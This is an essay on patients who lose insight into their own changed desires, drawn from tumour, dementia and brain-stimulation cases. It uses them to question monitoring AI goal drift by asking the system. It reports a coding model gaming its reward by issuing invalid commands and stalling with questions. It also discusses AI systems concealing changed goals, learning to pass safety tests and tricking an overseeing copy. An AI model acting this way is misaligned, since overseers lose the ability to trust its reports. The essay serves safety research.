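# Loss of insight into one's own changed motives, and what it implies for monitoring AI systems by asking them

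## Insight into one's own motives, and asking an AI system about its goals

Insight here means a person's awareness that their behaviour, character or desires have changed, and of what caused the change. Some brain diseases, injuries and treatments alter what a person wants and also weaken their insight. In *Behind closed doors*, a study of one family, the father denied that he was ill, but his relatives said he now watched television for hours, hoarded things, fixated on food and had lost his emotional responsiveness.

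Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems keep learning while people use them, and their goals could change as they learn. One obvious way to check for a change is to ask the system. The reliability of its answer depends on whether it can tell when its goals have changed.

### Unawareness in patients

Anosognosia is a person's unawareness of their own deficit or change, caused by brain disease or injury. Sigala, Cobandag and colleagues (2026), in *Insight and executive functions in acquired brain injury*, trace the term to the neurologist Babinski, who coined it for patients who denied being paralysed on one side after a stroke. It is now used more broadly. Gallingani, Tondelli and colleagues (2025), in *The association between anosognosia and neuropsychiatric symptoms in neurodegenerative dementias*, report that anosognosia occurs in 20% to 80% of people with Alzheimer's dementia. The range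 is wide probably because studies differ in their methods and in how ill their patients are. For the frontotemporal dementias, which affect the front and sides of the brain, they report a frequency of up to 75%.

Much of this research concerns unawareness of lost abilities, such as memory, rather than of changed desires. The most relevant disease is therefore behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia (bvFTD), a degenerative disease, mainly of the frontal lobes, that changes character and conduct early. *Psychological and Cognitive Markers of Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia* (Johnen and Bertoux, 2019) reports that patients rarely mention their symptoms unprompted, and when they do, they describe them briefly and shallowly. Some stay indifferent even when a doctor confronts them with the harm their behaviour has done to their families.

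Such an account can also be partly right. A 57-year-old patient in *Neuroanatomical and cellular degeneration associated with a social disorder*, a woman with a nursing degree, told doctors about mild memory problems, but her family described a new obsession with positivity and spirituality, a sudden attempt to sell her house and a lack of concern when someone close to her died. A doctor with only her answers would have looked for a memory disorder.

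Doctors need to know what the patient was like before the illness (the premorbid state), because the same behaviour may be a symptom in one person and lifelong temperament in another. They learn this mostly from an informant, a relative or other close observer who rates the patient. The difference between the informant's ratings and the patient's own is called a discrepancy score. Informants can also be slow to recognise a change, or mistake its cause. In *Artistic craving in fronto-temporal dementia* (Didic, De Anna and colleagues, 2026), a doctor named Ana recalls how her attentive, gentle husband became restless, drank more and made sexual jokes. She first took it for depression, and eventually had to make him see a neurologist. The family in *Behind closed doors* could date the first symptoms only in retrospect, to about eight years before the diagnosis.

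A confabulation is a false explanation of one's own act or state, given without intent to deceive. For example, a man who has begun to hoard might say, and believe, that he is saving things for a repair. An outdated self-description is a false account that fits how the person was before the change.

A change in desire and a loss of insight may occur together partly for anatomical reasons. In *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala*, Rolls (2023) treats motivation as the state in which a creature acts to obtain rewards or avoid punishers, and links the value of rewards to the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes above the eyes. Sigala and colleagues review one account that places drive, motivation and conscious self-monitoring in the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner faces of the frontal lobes. If that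 account is right, damage to this region could change what a person wants and also impair their ability to notice the change.

The same review uses the Cognitive Awareness Model to explain how this noticing might work. In the model, a person has a store of knowledge about their own abilities. A process called the comparator checks evidence about their current performance against this store and detects mismatches, which another process then records in the store. If the comparator fails, the person never detects the mismatch. If the recording fails, they may notice a mistake as it happens but later still describe themselves as they were years ago. Researchers call this form of outdated self-description a "petrified self".

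The support for this model is uneven. Sigala and colleagues point out that the evidence for the pattern across diseases consists of eight studies for Alzheimer's disease and a single imaging study for frontotemporal dementia. The model also concerns abilities rather than desires. A forgotten appointment is evidence of a failing memory, but someone who has come to want sweets, and gets them, has not failed at anything. This might make a changed desire harder to notice, though this is an inference from the model and not a finding.

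### Which AI systems go on changing

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by running its input through a very large set of numbers called weights, which are adjusted during training. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples. Its effects can spread well beyond those examples. In emergent misalignment, for instance, fine-tuning on narrow bad examples such as insecure code produces broad harmful behaviour. In continual learning, training continues while the system is in use, so the weights keep changing.

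Most systems do not yet work this way. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how developers usually train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then release it. The model learns nothing from its conversations with users until the developers train and test a new version. When a chatbot recalls a user's name, it looks the name up in stored text, and its weights do not change.

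Agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, mostly follow the same pattern. *Memento-Skills* (2026) attributes this to the cost and complexity of continual weight updates, and its agent accumulates skills in an external memory instead. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with frozen weights and an external memory succeeded 2.6 times as often as a version that only looked things up in a fixed collection of documents.

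In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) compared learning through context alone with also updating the model's weights. They gave one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, 109 tasks from four environments and let it learn from its own attempts. Keeping past attempts in the context, the text the model has in front of it, raised mean success from 28.8% to 49.4%. Also updating the weights by reinforcement learning (training on rewards for success) raised it to 51.6%. That small additional gain gives developers little reason to hurry to update weights, at least on tasks like these. But context has a size limit, so old and new experience compete for space, whereas weight updates persist without using any of it. Mirtaheri and colleagues cite an interpretation of updated weights as long-term memory and context as short-term memory.

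At least one commercial product has gone further. Cursor, a company that makes programming software, retrains its coding model Composer on its users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from interactions with the current version, turns them into reward signals, adjusts all the weights, tests the new version and releases it if it has not got worse. The cycle takes about five hours. Composer is an intermediate case, since its weights change several times a day but each version stays fixed while it serves users.

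Composer also picked up habits that nobody intended. The team at first discarded training examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command, so it learned to avoid the penalty for failure by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because the reward did not penalize it for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues noticed through monitoring that Composer was editing less often, and changed the reward.

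Motivational drift is a lasting, unintended change in what a system tends to pursue. Whether Composer's questions qualify is debatable, since one could equally call them a new means to the same reward. But the episode establishes that training on live use can shift a product's behaviour in a direction its makers did not choose.

### Drift in the weights and drift in a conversation

An agent can also drift from its goal within one long conversation, without any change to its weights. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated trading game. The researchers told each model to maximise profit, then pressured it to favour low emissions. They scored drift as 0 when all the money was in stocks that fitted the assigned goal and 1 when none was. Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini stayed close to 0. The researchers then had the other models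 continue from a record in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, and several continued the drift. Across all the settings, only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift.

Some models appeared to identify the correct goal but did not fully pursue it, for instance leaving money in the stocks they had bought earlier. A model's answer about its goal can therefore be correct while its behavior departs from that goal, even with no change in the weights.

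Starting a new conversation clears drift in the context, unless the agent has saved its history to a memory that it will read again, in which case someone can delete the entry. Drift in the weights persists in every new conversation, and the Oxford initiative notes that nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. This second kind is also the closer parallel to a patient whose brain has changed, and "motivational drift" here always means drift in the weights.

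### Byrnes's proposal for brain-like AI

The question is more pressing for a system that never stops learning. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has written at length about what would follow if engineers built an AI on the same principles as the brain. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* summarises his view that the brain consists of two interacting systems. The learning subsystem starts out knowing nothing and learns from experience during life. The steering subsystem is mostly hardwired and supplies the goals, priorities and reward signals that shape the learning.

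Byrnes assigns more than 90% of the human brain's volume to the learning part, including the cortex, and the steering part is essentially the hypothalamus and brainstem. The steering part has no direct access to learned concepts such as debt or popularity. An explicit goal like getting out of debt arises between the two, from built-in drives working on learned content. *New version of Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety*, on the 2026 revision of his series, gives as its core thesis that brain-like systems will have explicit reward functions, and that the design of these is critical to whether the systems are safe. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.)

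On this view, training and use are not separate. When a language model reconciles two conflicting facts, it changes its weights if this happens during training, but only its temporary internal activity if it happens in a conversation. A brain does the same thing in both cases. Byrnes thinks continual learning is essential for a capable brain-like system but bad for safety, because a system that sincerely tries to behave well today will go on having new thoughts, and nothing guarantees that it will still be trying in six months. He likes the idea of keeping a saved copy of the earlier system with a veto over the later one, but has reservations. The later system might trick the copy, or it might have changed for the better and be held back by the copy.

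An AI system with Byrnes's division between learning and steering parts would answer questions about itself using abstract concepts, which belong to the learning part. It could name its explicit goals, but it would have to infer what the steering part rewards, much as people work out their own drives by watching what they do.

### Asking the system

Self-report monitoring means looking for motivational drift by asking an AI system about its goals and dispositions, at intervals or after each update, and comparing the answers over time. It takes little effort, because the answers come in plain language and anyone who can send the system a message can collect them without access to its weights. Behavioural tests can only sample from an enormous range of inputs, whereas a system might be able to say what it would do in circumstances the testers never thought of. The method assumes that the system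 has some privileged access, meaning information about its own states that an outside observer with the same inputs would lack.

Outside tests can miss changes that a good self-report might reveal. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, took a model that reasons before it answers and fine-tuned it on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. Up to a share of three quarters, the model's answers looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice, so a behavioural test in the normal setting would have missed the change. But readings of the model's internal activity moved steadily as the harmful share increased, and the answers also shifted when the reasoning was switched off.

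Kaplan nonetheless rejects asking the model, because its self-description comes from the same weights that may have changed. This seems too quick. A patient's self-description also comes from the brain that changed, yet some patients with frontotemporal dementia keep their insight. A model with altered weights might likewise produce a new self-description that is accurate. The shared source is a reason to doubt the self-description, but experiments are needed to determine how much.

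Under continual learning, a system that learns from all its conversations also learns from the monitoring. The Oxford initiative raises the concern that repeated safety tests might teach a system to pass tests instead of to be safe. Regular questions about its goals could similarly teach it which answers please the questioner.

A report that nothing has changed can be false in three ways:

- **The change is not registered.** Whatever the system draws on to describe itself has not taken the change in, and it gives an outdated self-description.
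- **The change is registered but explained away.** The system acknowledges behaving differently and gives a wrong reason, as in confabulation.
- **The change is known and concealed.** The system represents the change correctly and says otherwise.

Better incentives for honesty, or a good lie detector, would help only when an AI system is concealing a change in its goals. They would not reveal a change the system has not detected. The evidence from patients concerns changes that they either fail to notice or explain away, and it is of little use for understanding deliberate concealment.

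The argument from patients to AI systems then runs as follows.

1. An AI system that goes on learning in use can undergo motivational drift. If developers could reliably hold its goals fixed, there would be nothing to monitor.
2. Self-report monitoring detects drift only if the system's account of its goals changes when the goals do.
3. In people the two come apart. Disease or treatment changes what patients want, and many of them sincerely deny the change, miss it or explain it away. This step fails if most such patients in fact know and keep quiet, or if their relatives are the ones who are mistaken.
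4. The causes are ones that an AI system could share. Either the change also impairs whatever would have detected it, or it leaves an old self-description in place. This is the most exposed step, because disease destroys tissue while training adjusts a network that goes on working. If patients lose insight only through general mental decline, the human evidence says little about AI.
5. Language models do show such a gap, in that training can change their conduct without a matching change in what they say about themselves. Researchers can test this directly, by changing a model and then asking it.
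6. A sincere report of unchanged goals is therefore weak evidence that the goals are unchanged, and developers need an outside check, the counterpart of an informant. The conclusion would weaken if training could make a model's reports about its own changes reliable.

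## Case reports of tumours and brain stimulation that changed what people wanted

The third step of that argument, that people's desires can change without their noticing or admitting it, rests partly on reports of single patients. Cases involving tumours and electrodes are especially informative because a surgeon can remove a tumour and a doctor can turn down an electrode, so they can sometimes watch a desire disappear and return. They can't do this with a degenerative disease such as bvFTD.

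### Tumours

Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow, neurologists at the University of Virginia, published the best-known case in the *Archives of Neurology* in 2003. Their patient was a 40-year-old schoolteacher. According to CBS News' *Tumor Goes, So Does Bad Behavior*, he began collecting pornography in 2000, particularly images of children and adolescents, and later made sexual advances to his young stepdaughter. His wife called the police. *Putting the Brain On Trial* (Pinto, 2003) adds that he had kept the pornography secret and that his wife put him out of the house.

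A court convicted him of child molestation, and a judge gave him the choice of completing a programme for sexual addiction or going to jail. The programme expelled him for propositioning staff and other participants. The day before his sentencing, he went to hospital with a headache, talked of suicide and said he was afraid he would rape his landlady. Burns recalled that some staff were concerned the man was faking an illness to avoid court. But he could not copy drawings and did not seem to mind that he had urinated on himself. A scan showed an egg-sized tumour in the right orbitofrontal cortex, which Rolls links to the value of rewards. After surgeons removed the tumour, the urges faded, he completed a second programme, and he eventually moved back in with his family.

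The man's headaches later returned, and he began collecting pornography again. Pinto dates the headaches to seven months after the operation, while CBS News and a later scholarly summary, *From Neuroscience to Law*, put the relapse at about a year. The tumour had regrown, and a second operation in 2002 ended the urges again. By the time of the relapse the man knew what the tumour had done to him, yet he collected the pornography in secret, and neither news report mentions him going to his doctors because of it.

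He told his doctors that he had never done such things before, and that he knew they were wrong but the "pleasure principle" overrode his restraint. Swerdlow said the man knew his conduct was wrong but thought there was nothing wrong with him. Swerdlow also said that, after the diagnosis, the man was relieved not to be the "evil" person he had believed he was destined to become. These two remarks do not quite fit together, since someone who thinks he is turning evil does think something is wrong with him. He probably mistook the urges for his own character rather than recognizing them as a symptom.

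The case is therefore a weaker example of lost insight than its fame suggests. The schoolteacher knew about his desires, knew that other people would condemn them, and hid them. If his wife had asked, he would more likely have lied than sincerely denied having them. Neither he nor anyone else knew the cause until the scan.

It is also unclear whether the tumour gave him a new desire. Burns thought it might have released existing urges, but said that nobody knew. Joyal (2023), in *The Neuroanatomical Bases of Pedophilia*, reviewed 64 published cases of sexual offending against children after brain damage, and argued that such cases look more like general impulsivity or heightened sexual drive than a new sexual interest. This patient also propositioned nurses and classmates, which fits that description. On either reading, what he tended to pursue changed, but on Joyal's the change was mostly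 a loss of restraint.

*An unusual case of acquired pedophilic behavior* (Sartori, Scarpazza and Codognotto, 2016) describes a second, quite different case: a respected 64-year-old paediatrician who was caught behaving sexually towards a child in a kindergarten doctor's office. He had left the door wide open. When he was arrested, he seemed not to grasp how serious the act was, morally or legally. His wife said he had become irritable about two years earlier. After that change, he stole postcards from museum shops and looked at pornography without worrying that she might walk in.

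He had a clivus chordoma, a rare, slow-growing tumour that starts in the bone at the base of the skull. It was pressing on his orbitofrontal cortex and his hypothalamus, which helps to regulate sexual drive. He did badly on tests of moral reasoning and of attributing emotions to other people. After surgeons removed the tumour, both the urges and the impairments receded. Sartori and colleagues suggest that pressure on the hypothalamus changed his desire while pressure on the orbitofrontal cortex removed his restraint, and that neither alone would have been enough. One case is not enough to test this explanation. If it is right, the same tumour changed what he wanted and separately damaged his ability to judge it.

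The schoolteacher kept his behaviour secret, which implies that he expected disapproval. The paediatrician's open door suggests that he didn't expect any, although he may just have planned poorly.

In a third case, the man regained part of his insight. Occhipinti, Di Paolo and colleagues (2026), in *Sexual assault by a gynecologist with two frontal lobe meningiomas*, report on a doctor in his seventies with no earlier complaints against him. (Meningiomas are usually benign tumours of the membranes around the brain.) A patient accused him of assaulting her during an examination in October 2021, and said he had seemed unaware that he was doing anything improper. His wife and daughter, both physicians, had noticed irritability and low mood for a year or two before that, and had put it down to his retirement. He did not see a neurologist until October 2023, when he had no insight into his difficulties.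 After surgery he recognised that he was ill, but not that what he had allegedly done was wrong.

That last observation is suggestive, but the case is hard to interpret. After the operation he fell, bled inside the skull and needed emergency surgery. By the time a court-appointed neurologist examined him in June 2024, his dementia was too severe for formal testing. Occhipinti and colleagues think the tumours may have triggered decline in an already vulnerable brain, but do not treat them as the sole cause.

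Frontal tumours can cause changes unrelated to sex. *Treatment of Psychiatric Symptoms Associated With a Frontal Lobe Tumor* describes a boy, "Jimmy", who began to have mood swings and long crying fits at seven and later became violent and suicidal. Doctors diagnosed attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, bipolar disorder and conduct disorder at various times. When he was 12, a scan showed a small mass in his left frontal lobe, which his doctors decided to leave in place while treating him with drugs. It had grown by the time he was 16, and surgeons removed it. His mother called the recovery "nearly instantaneous", and he was still well a year later. The report includes her description of his anger but almost nothing about how he understood it. He was also so young when his symptoms began that he had little earlier self to compare with.

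Damage to the orbitofrontal cortex does not always remove insight. *Out-of-Control Sexual Behavior in an Orbitofrontal Cortex-Damaged Elderly Patient* describes a 75-year-old man who saw doctors about his memory in 2008, having injured that region in a fall in 1966. He told them himself that for the past year he had felt a strong desire when he met younger women and could not stop himself from approaching them. He was religious, and was ashamed because this went against his principles. The forty-year gap makes it uncertain that the injury caused the urges, but if it did, his own report would have been enough to reveal the change.

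### Electrodes

Deep brain stimulation is an established treatment for Parkinson's disease. Surgeons implant thin electrodes in the brain and connect them to a battery-powered stimulator under the skin, and doctors then adjust the current. Older experiments used brief pulses of current to find out what different parts of the brain do.

In *Physical Control of the Mind*, the physiologist José Delgado describes two patients who interpreted movements caused by brain stimulation differently. When he stimulated one patient's left parietal cortex, the right hand closed into a fist. The patient knew the movement was involuntary, could not prevent it even when warned, and remarked that the doctor's electricity must be stronger than their own will. In the other patient, stimulating the internal capsule, a bundle of fibres deep in the brain, made the head turn and the body move slowly to one side,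 as though the patient were looking for something. Delgado repeated this six times over two days. The patient regarded the movement as spontaneous and always gave a reason for it, such as looking for slippers or having heard a noise.

This second patient is often used to illustrate confabulation, but Delgado pointed out that the pulse might have caused a hallucination, which then made the patient look around. In that case, "I heard a noise" would have been an accurate report of an experience. The case also concerns a movement, not a lasting desire. It does suggest that people may explain an action as their own when it looks purposeful, but not when it has no apparent purpose, such as a fist closing for no reason.

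*Physical Control of the Mind* also describes stimulation that affected desire more directly. One woman ended a session by saying she wanted to marry the therapist. She behaved properly towards him before and after stimulation, and stimulating other points in her brain did not have this effect.

The Dutch report *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004) gives a much more detailed comparison within one person. A 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease had electrodes in his subthalamic nucleus, a brain structure that helps control movement. Three years after the operation he was in a manic state, with chaotic behaviour, grandiose ideas and serious debts, and a mood stabiliser did not help. When doctors changed the stimulation settings, his insight and judgement returned, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so bad that he could not leave his bed. They could not find a setting that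 controlled both the mania and the Parkinson's symptoms.

This left him to choose between living in a nursing home, lucid but bedridden, and living on a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move. The doctors asked him while he was lucid, when they considered him competent, and he chose the ward. He could foresee that he would lose his judgement, and he accepted this so that he could move. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, retell the case and explain that the margin between the two states had narrowed as his disease progressed.

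Milder changes may be harder for the patient to notice. *Hypomania as an adverse effect of subthalamic nucleus stimulation* (2006) describes two people with Parkinson's disease whose movement improved greatly and who complained of no side effects. Their families complained of hypomania, a milder form of mania, but neither patient was aware of it. It went away when doctors readjusted the stimulation. According to the report, full mania is by contrast obvious to both patient and physician, though the Dutch patient's loss of insight suggests that this is not always so.

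The patient with the best insight had a harmless new desire, which was to listen to Johnny Cash. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes "Mr. B.", who had had obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. Surgeons placed electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a region that processes reward. Over six months, with behavioural therapy added, his score on a standard symptom scale fell from 33 (extremely severe) to 8 (mild). He felt confident and calm, and began to call himself "Mr. B. II".

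For decades the patient had stuck to the Rolling Stones, the Beatles and Dutch-language songs, and music had never mattered much to him. About half a year after surgery for deep brain stimulation (DBS), he heard Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. From then on he listened almost exclusively to Cash and bought all his records. He told his doctors that he was turning into a Johnny Cash fan, and said it seemed "as if Johnny Cash goes together with DBS".

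Whenever Mr. B.'s stimulators ran down or accidentally switched off, he went back to his old favourites. Mantione and colleagues write that he then ignored Cash "unconsciously". So although he could describe the new taste and link it to the device, he may not have noticed losing it. The researchers considered whether the music was a new compulsion, but rejected this because he enjoyed it and felt no distress if someone stopped him listening. They could not rule out that stimulation acted indirectly, by making him more confident and therefore more drawn to Cash's image.

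### Four questions about each patient

The table asks the same questions about each of the main cases. "Not recorded" means that the report does not give the patient's view.

| Patient | Knew of the desire? | Knew it was new? | Judged it wrong? | Attributed it to the brain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolteacher, orbitofrontal tumour | Yes | Yes, by his own account | Yes | Not before the scan |
| Paediatrician, chordoma | Not recorded | Not recorded | Apparently not | Not recorded |
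| Gynaecologist, two meningiomas | Not recorded | Not recorded | Apparently not, even after surgery | No, but after surgery he knew he was ill |
| Boy, frontal tumour | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| Former carpenter, old orbitofrontal injury | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not recorded |
| Delgado's head-turning patient | Named desires that may not have existed | No | Does not arise | No |
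| Parkinson's patient, manic | Not recorded | No insight | Judgement impaired | No insight |
| Same patient, lucid | Yes | Yes | Accepted it in order to move | Yes |
| Mr. B., Johnny Cash | Yes | Yes | No, he enjoyed it | Yes |

The answers for the lucid Parkinson's patient are inferred from the choice he made, and those for the paediatrician from how he behaved when he was arrested.

Still, "loss of insight" covers several different failures, and a patient can have one without the others. The schoolteacher knew that his conduct was wrong but not that he was ill. After surgery, the gynaecologist knew that he was ill but apparently did not see that his conduct had been wrong. Delgado's patient did not recognise the real cause of the behaviour and gave a different one.

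The schoolteacher would have given a misleading answer to "Is anything wrong with you?", but he could have correctly answered "Do you want things that you did not want two years ago?" if he had been willing to. Similarly, when we monitor an AI system by asking it about itself, "has your goal changed?" and "is your goal a bad one?" are separate questions, and a correct answer to one is little evidence about the other.

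The reports on three of the four tumour patients do not record whether the desire felt new to the patient, which is the detail that matters most for monitoring by self-report. Doctors were trying to make a diagnosis and courts were trying to determine guilt, and neither task depends much on whether the desire felt new.

### What single cases can establish

A single well-described patient is enough to refute a universal claim. The schoolteacher is a counterexample to the claim that anyone who knows an urge is wrong will also recognise it as a symptom. The hypomanic Parkinson's patients come close to being counterexamples to the claim that people always know when their desires have changed, though their families noticed a change in mood and behaviour rather than a particular new desire.

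Reversals help identify the cause of a change. When the schoolteacher's urges faded after his first operation, the threat of prison or the second treatment programme could have been the reason. The urges then returned with the tumour and disappeared after the second operation, which makes those explanations much less likely. Mr. B.'s tastes also switched back more than once, but these were accidents rather than planned tests, and he may have known when the device was off. A change in only one direction is weaker evidence. *Subtle clinical signs of a meningioma in an adult* describes a man who reported that his heavy drinking stopped by itself after surgeons removed a frontal tumour. It is only a hypothesis, based on that one report, that the tumour had caused the drinking.

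Reversal after treatment is also better evidence about the changed desire than about the lost insight, because doctors seldom assess insight both before and after. In *Mental Insanity Assessment of Pedophilia*, Scarpazza, Pennati and Sartori (2018) describe a man whom experts examined nine months after his meningioma was removed. By then he understood the gravity of his acts, but Scarpazza and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether he understood it when he committed them. The Dutch Parkinson's patient provides the strongest evidence about insight, because his insight and judgement returned when doctors changed the stimulator settings.

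These reports cannot show how common any pattern is, and the way cases get published probably skews the sample. Courts see people who did harm and were careless enough to get caught. Someone who feels a new urge, recognises it as alien and resists it will not appear in a forensic journal. Defendants also have a motive to seem not to have understood what they were doing. Italian law, as Occhipinti and colleagues explain, holds people criminally responsible only if they could understand and control their actions. Court cases therefore probably overstate how often patients fail to see that an act is wrong.

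Some of the experts have a stake as well. Scarpazza and colleagues argue that both men in their article should count as not guilty by reason of insanity. They also report that prosecutors had used the small number of published cases to dismiss the idea that brain disease can cause paedophilic behaviour, which they give as a reason to publish more cases. That aim is legitimate, but it means part of this literature grew out of courtroom disputes.

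Clinical cases are selected differently, because a patient without insight usually reaches a neurologist only if someone else notices the change and takes it for an illness. Cases that nobody notices are missing from the literature. Recognising the illness can take a long time even when the relatives are doctors, as it did in the gynaecologist's family. Informants can also hold on to an outdated picture of the patient. *Child Abuse* describes a woman whose large frontal meningioma was found after her arrest for neglect. Her husband questioned the charges, recalling how devoted she had once been to helping abused women and children.

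Journals then favour the striking cases. Leentjens and colleagues warn of a serious risk of publication bias when the evidence for new uses of brain stimulation comes from case histories and small series. Mr. B.'s story is memorable because his new preference was for Johnny Cash, and a report of a patient who came to prefer tea to coffee would probably not have been published.

*Idiopathic and acquired pedophilia as two distinct disorders* tabulates the symptoms of 19 patients and lists a lack of insight for only some of them. The others may have had full insight, or nobody may have asked, so collecting the cases does not show how many patients lacked insight.

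## Patients' accounts compared with their relatives' accounts

Researchers estimate how common lost insight is by giving patients and their relatives the same questionnaire and comparing the answers. When a patient and a relative disagree, however, the comparison does not show which of them is wrong.

### Calculating a discrepancy score

The simplest discrepancy score is the patient's rating of how they are now minus the informant's rating of the same thing. A more careful version compares ratings of change. Temp, Kasper and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of “insight” into behavioral changes in ALS*, used a questionnaire called the Frontal Systems Behavior Scale. Patients and informants each rate how often the patient shows 46 behaviours, once for the time before the illness and once for the present. The items cover apathy, disinhibition and executive dysfunction, which means trouble with planning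 and organising. The calculation has three steps:

1. Subtract the patient's rating of their earlier self from their rating of their present self. This is the change the patient reports.
2. Do the same with the informant's two ratings.
3. Subtract the informant's change from the patient's change.

A negative result means the patient reports less change than the informant does. Temp and colleagues adjusted the scores for age, sex and education, and counted insight as retained if the result was above −20.

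Using the change in a relative's ratings, rather than the present ratings alone, reduces the effect of the relative's standing opinion of the patient. A woman who has always thought her husband lazy will rate him as lazy both before and after he fell ill, so subtracting one rating from the other removes that opinion.

In *Cognition and behaviour in frontotemporal dementia with and without amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, Saxon, Thompson and colleagues (2020) used the same questionnaire with 15 patients who had bvFTD and eight who had both frontotemporal dementia and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis is the most common form of motor neurone disease and progressively paralyses the muscles. The table gives the median change that patients and relatives each reported.

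| Patients | Type of change | Patients' own report | Informants' report | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bvFTD | Apathy | 1 | 38 | −37 |
| bvFTD | Disinhibition | 0 | 19 | −19 |
| bvFTD | Executive dysfunction | 8 | 41 | −33 |
| Dementia with motor neurone disease | Apathy | 9 | 26.5 | −17.5 |
| Dementia with motor neurone disease | Disinhibition | 3.5 | 13 | −9.5 |
| Dementia with motor neurone disease | Executive dysfunction | 8 | 14 | −6 |

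The last column is only approximate, because the median patient and the median informant need not come from the same family.

Apathy is the most relevant change here because it is a loss of motivation. Informants reported a very large increase in apathy, while the typical bvFTD patient reported almost no increase. A patient with an outdated self-description would answer this way, because someone who still pictures their earlier self will rate their past and present selves the same. The loss of insight was not universal, since at least one patient reported a 29-point increase in apathy.

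The bvFTD patients acknowledged about a fifth of the executive problems that informants described, but almost none of the apathy or disinhibition. The other group's accounts were also closest to their informants' on executive problems. This supports the earlier suggestion that people notice a lost ability more easily than a changed desire, but only weakly, because there were so few patients.

The gap was smaller in patients who also had motor neurone disease, and it was not statistically significant, though with only eight patients a real gap could easily have failed to reach significance. Saxon and colleagues think these patients had kept more insight, consistent with their milder changes in behaviour. Milder change cannot be the whole explanation, since these patients reported about a third of the apathy that their informants saw, while the bvFTD patients reported about a fortieth. But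 the informants may also have missed some changes in behaviour. Saxon and colleagues point out that caring for a physically disabled person may leave little attention for such changes, and that a relative may take them for a natural reaction to a terrible diagnosis. Either would narrow the gap even if the patients had no more insight.

The study by Temp and colleagues covered 83 people with motor neurone disease. Only the group with dementia fell below the cut-off, and it did so for disinhibition and executive dysfunction but not for apathy. That group had four patients, too few to say much about dementia. Informants reported that the behaviour of the other 79 patients had changed too, but as groups these patients kept their insight by this measure. Those with marked behavioural problems had less insight than those without. So a serious brain disease can change behaviour without removing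 insight.

Temp and colleagues also found that patients with a higher estimated IQ before the illness had worse insight into their apathy. Research on other diseases had led the team to expect the opposite. If the finding holds up, general intelligence does not protect a person from missing this kind of change.

### Self-ratings that fit the earlier person

A discrepancy score measures how far apart two accounts are, but not what kind of mistake the patient is making. Rankin, Baldwin and colleagues (2005), in *Self awareness and personality change in dementia*, designed a study that could identify the kind of mistake. They recruited 12 patients with the frontal variant of frontotemporal dementia (roughly what doctors now call bvFTD), 10 with early Alzheimer's disease and 11 healthy older adults.

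Each participant filled in the Interpersonal Adjectives Scales, a questionnaire on eight traits that describe how a person deals with others, such as warmth, coldness and assertiveness. A close relative filled it in twice, once for how the participant was now and once for how they had been before the illness. For healthy participants, the comparison point was before retirement, or five years earlier if they were still working. Rankin and colleagues converted all ratings to a scale on which the general population averages 50, with a standard deviation of 10.

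They then took the absolute difference between the self-rating and the relative's present rating on each trait, and added up the eight differences. The total was about 147 for the frontotemporal patients, 95 for the Alzheimer's patients and 69 for the healthy adults. Some disagreement is normal, since healthy people and their relatives differed by about nine points per trait. The frontotemporal patients and their relatives differed by about twice as much. The Alzheimer's total did not differ significantly from the healthy one.

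The frontotemporal patients had also changed the most, so they had more changes to overlook. They still had the poorest insight after Rankin and colleagues adjusted for the amount of change.

The frontotemporal patients mostly rated themselves too favorably, as more outgoing and self-assured, and less cold, aloof and submissive, than their relatives rated them. The healthy adults, if anything, rated themselves slightly less favorably than their relatives did. The next table compares the patients' average self-rating with each of the two descriptions by relatives. A figure near zero means close agreement.

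| Trait | Self-rating minus relative's present rating | Self-rating minus relative's premorbid rating |
|---|---|---|
| Assured, dominant | +8.9 | −7.1 |
| Arrogant, calculating | +0.2 | −0.7 |
| Cold-hearted | −15.5 | −4.8 |
| Aloof, introverted | −20.7 | +1.3 |
| Unassured, submissive | −15.4 | +1.2 |
| Unassuming, ingenuous | −5.2 | −7.0 |
| Warm, agreeable | +12.3 | +4.9 |
| Outgoing, extraverted | +18.8 | −2.6 |

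Aloofness is the clearest example. According to the relatives, the patients had become about 22 points more aloof. The patients rated themselves about 21 points lower than the relatives now did, within about a point of how the relatives remembered them. Rankin and colleagues judged that the patients' self-ratings were closer to the relatives' description of them before the illness on six of the eight traits, and called the other two ties. One of the six, assurance, is marginal, because the patients placed themselves almost halfway between the relatives' past and present descriptions.

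Careless or confused answering does not easily explain this pattern, though it is a real concern when apathetic patients fill in a long form. Random answers would be unrelated to a patient's character at any age, and one patient's errors would tend to offset another's. There is no reason the average of such answers should fall within three points of the relatives' memories on aloofness, submissiveness and sociability, all of which had changed by 16 points or more. Rankin and colleagues conclude that the patients still saw themselves as they were before the illness and had not updated that view.

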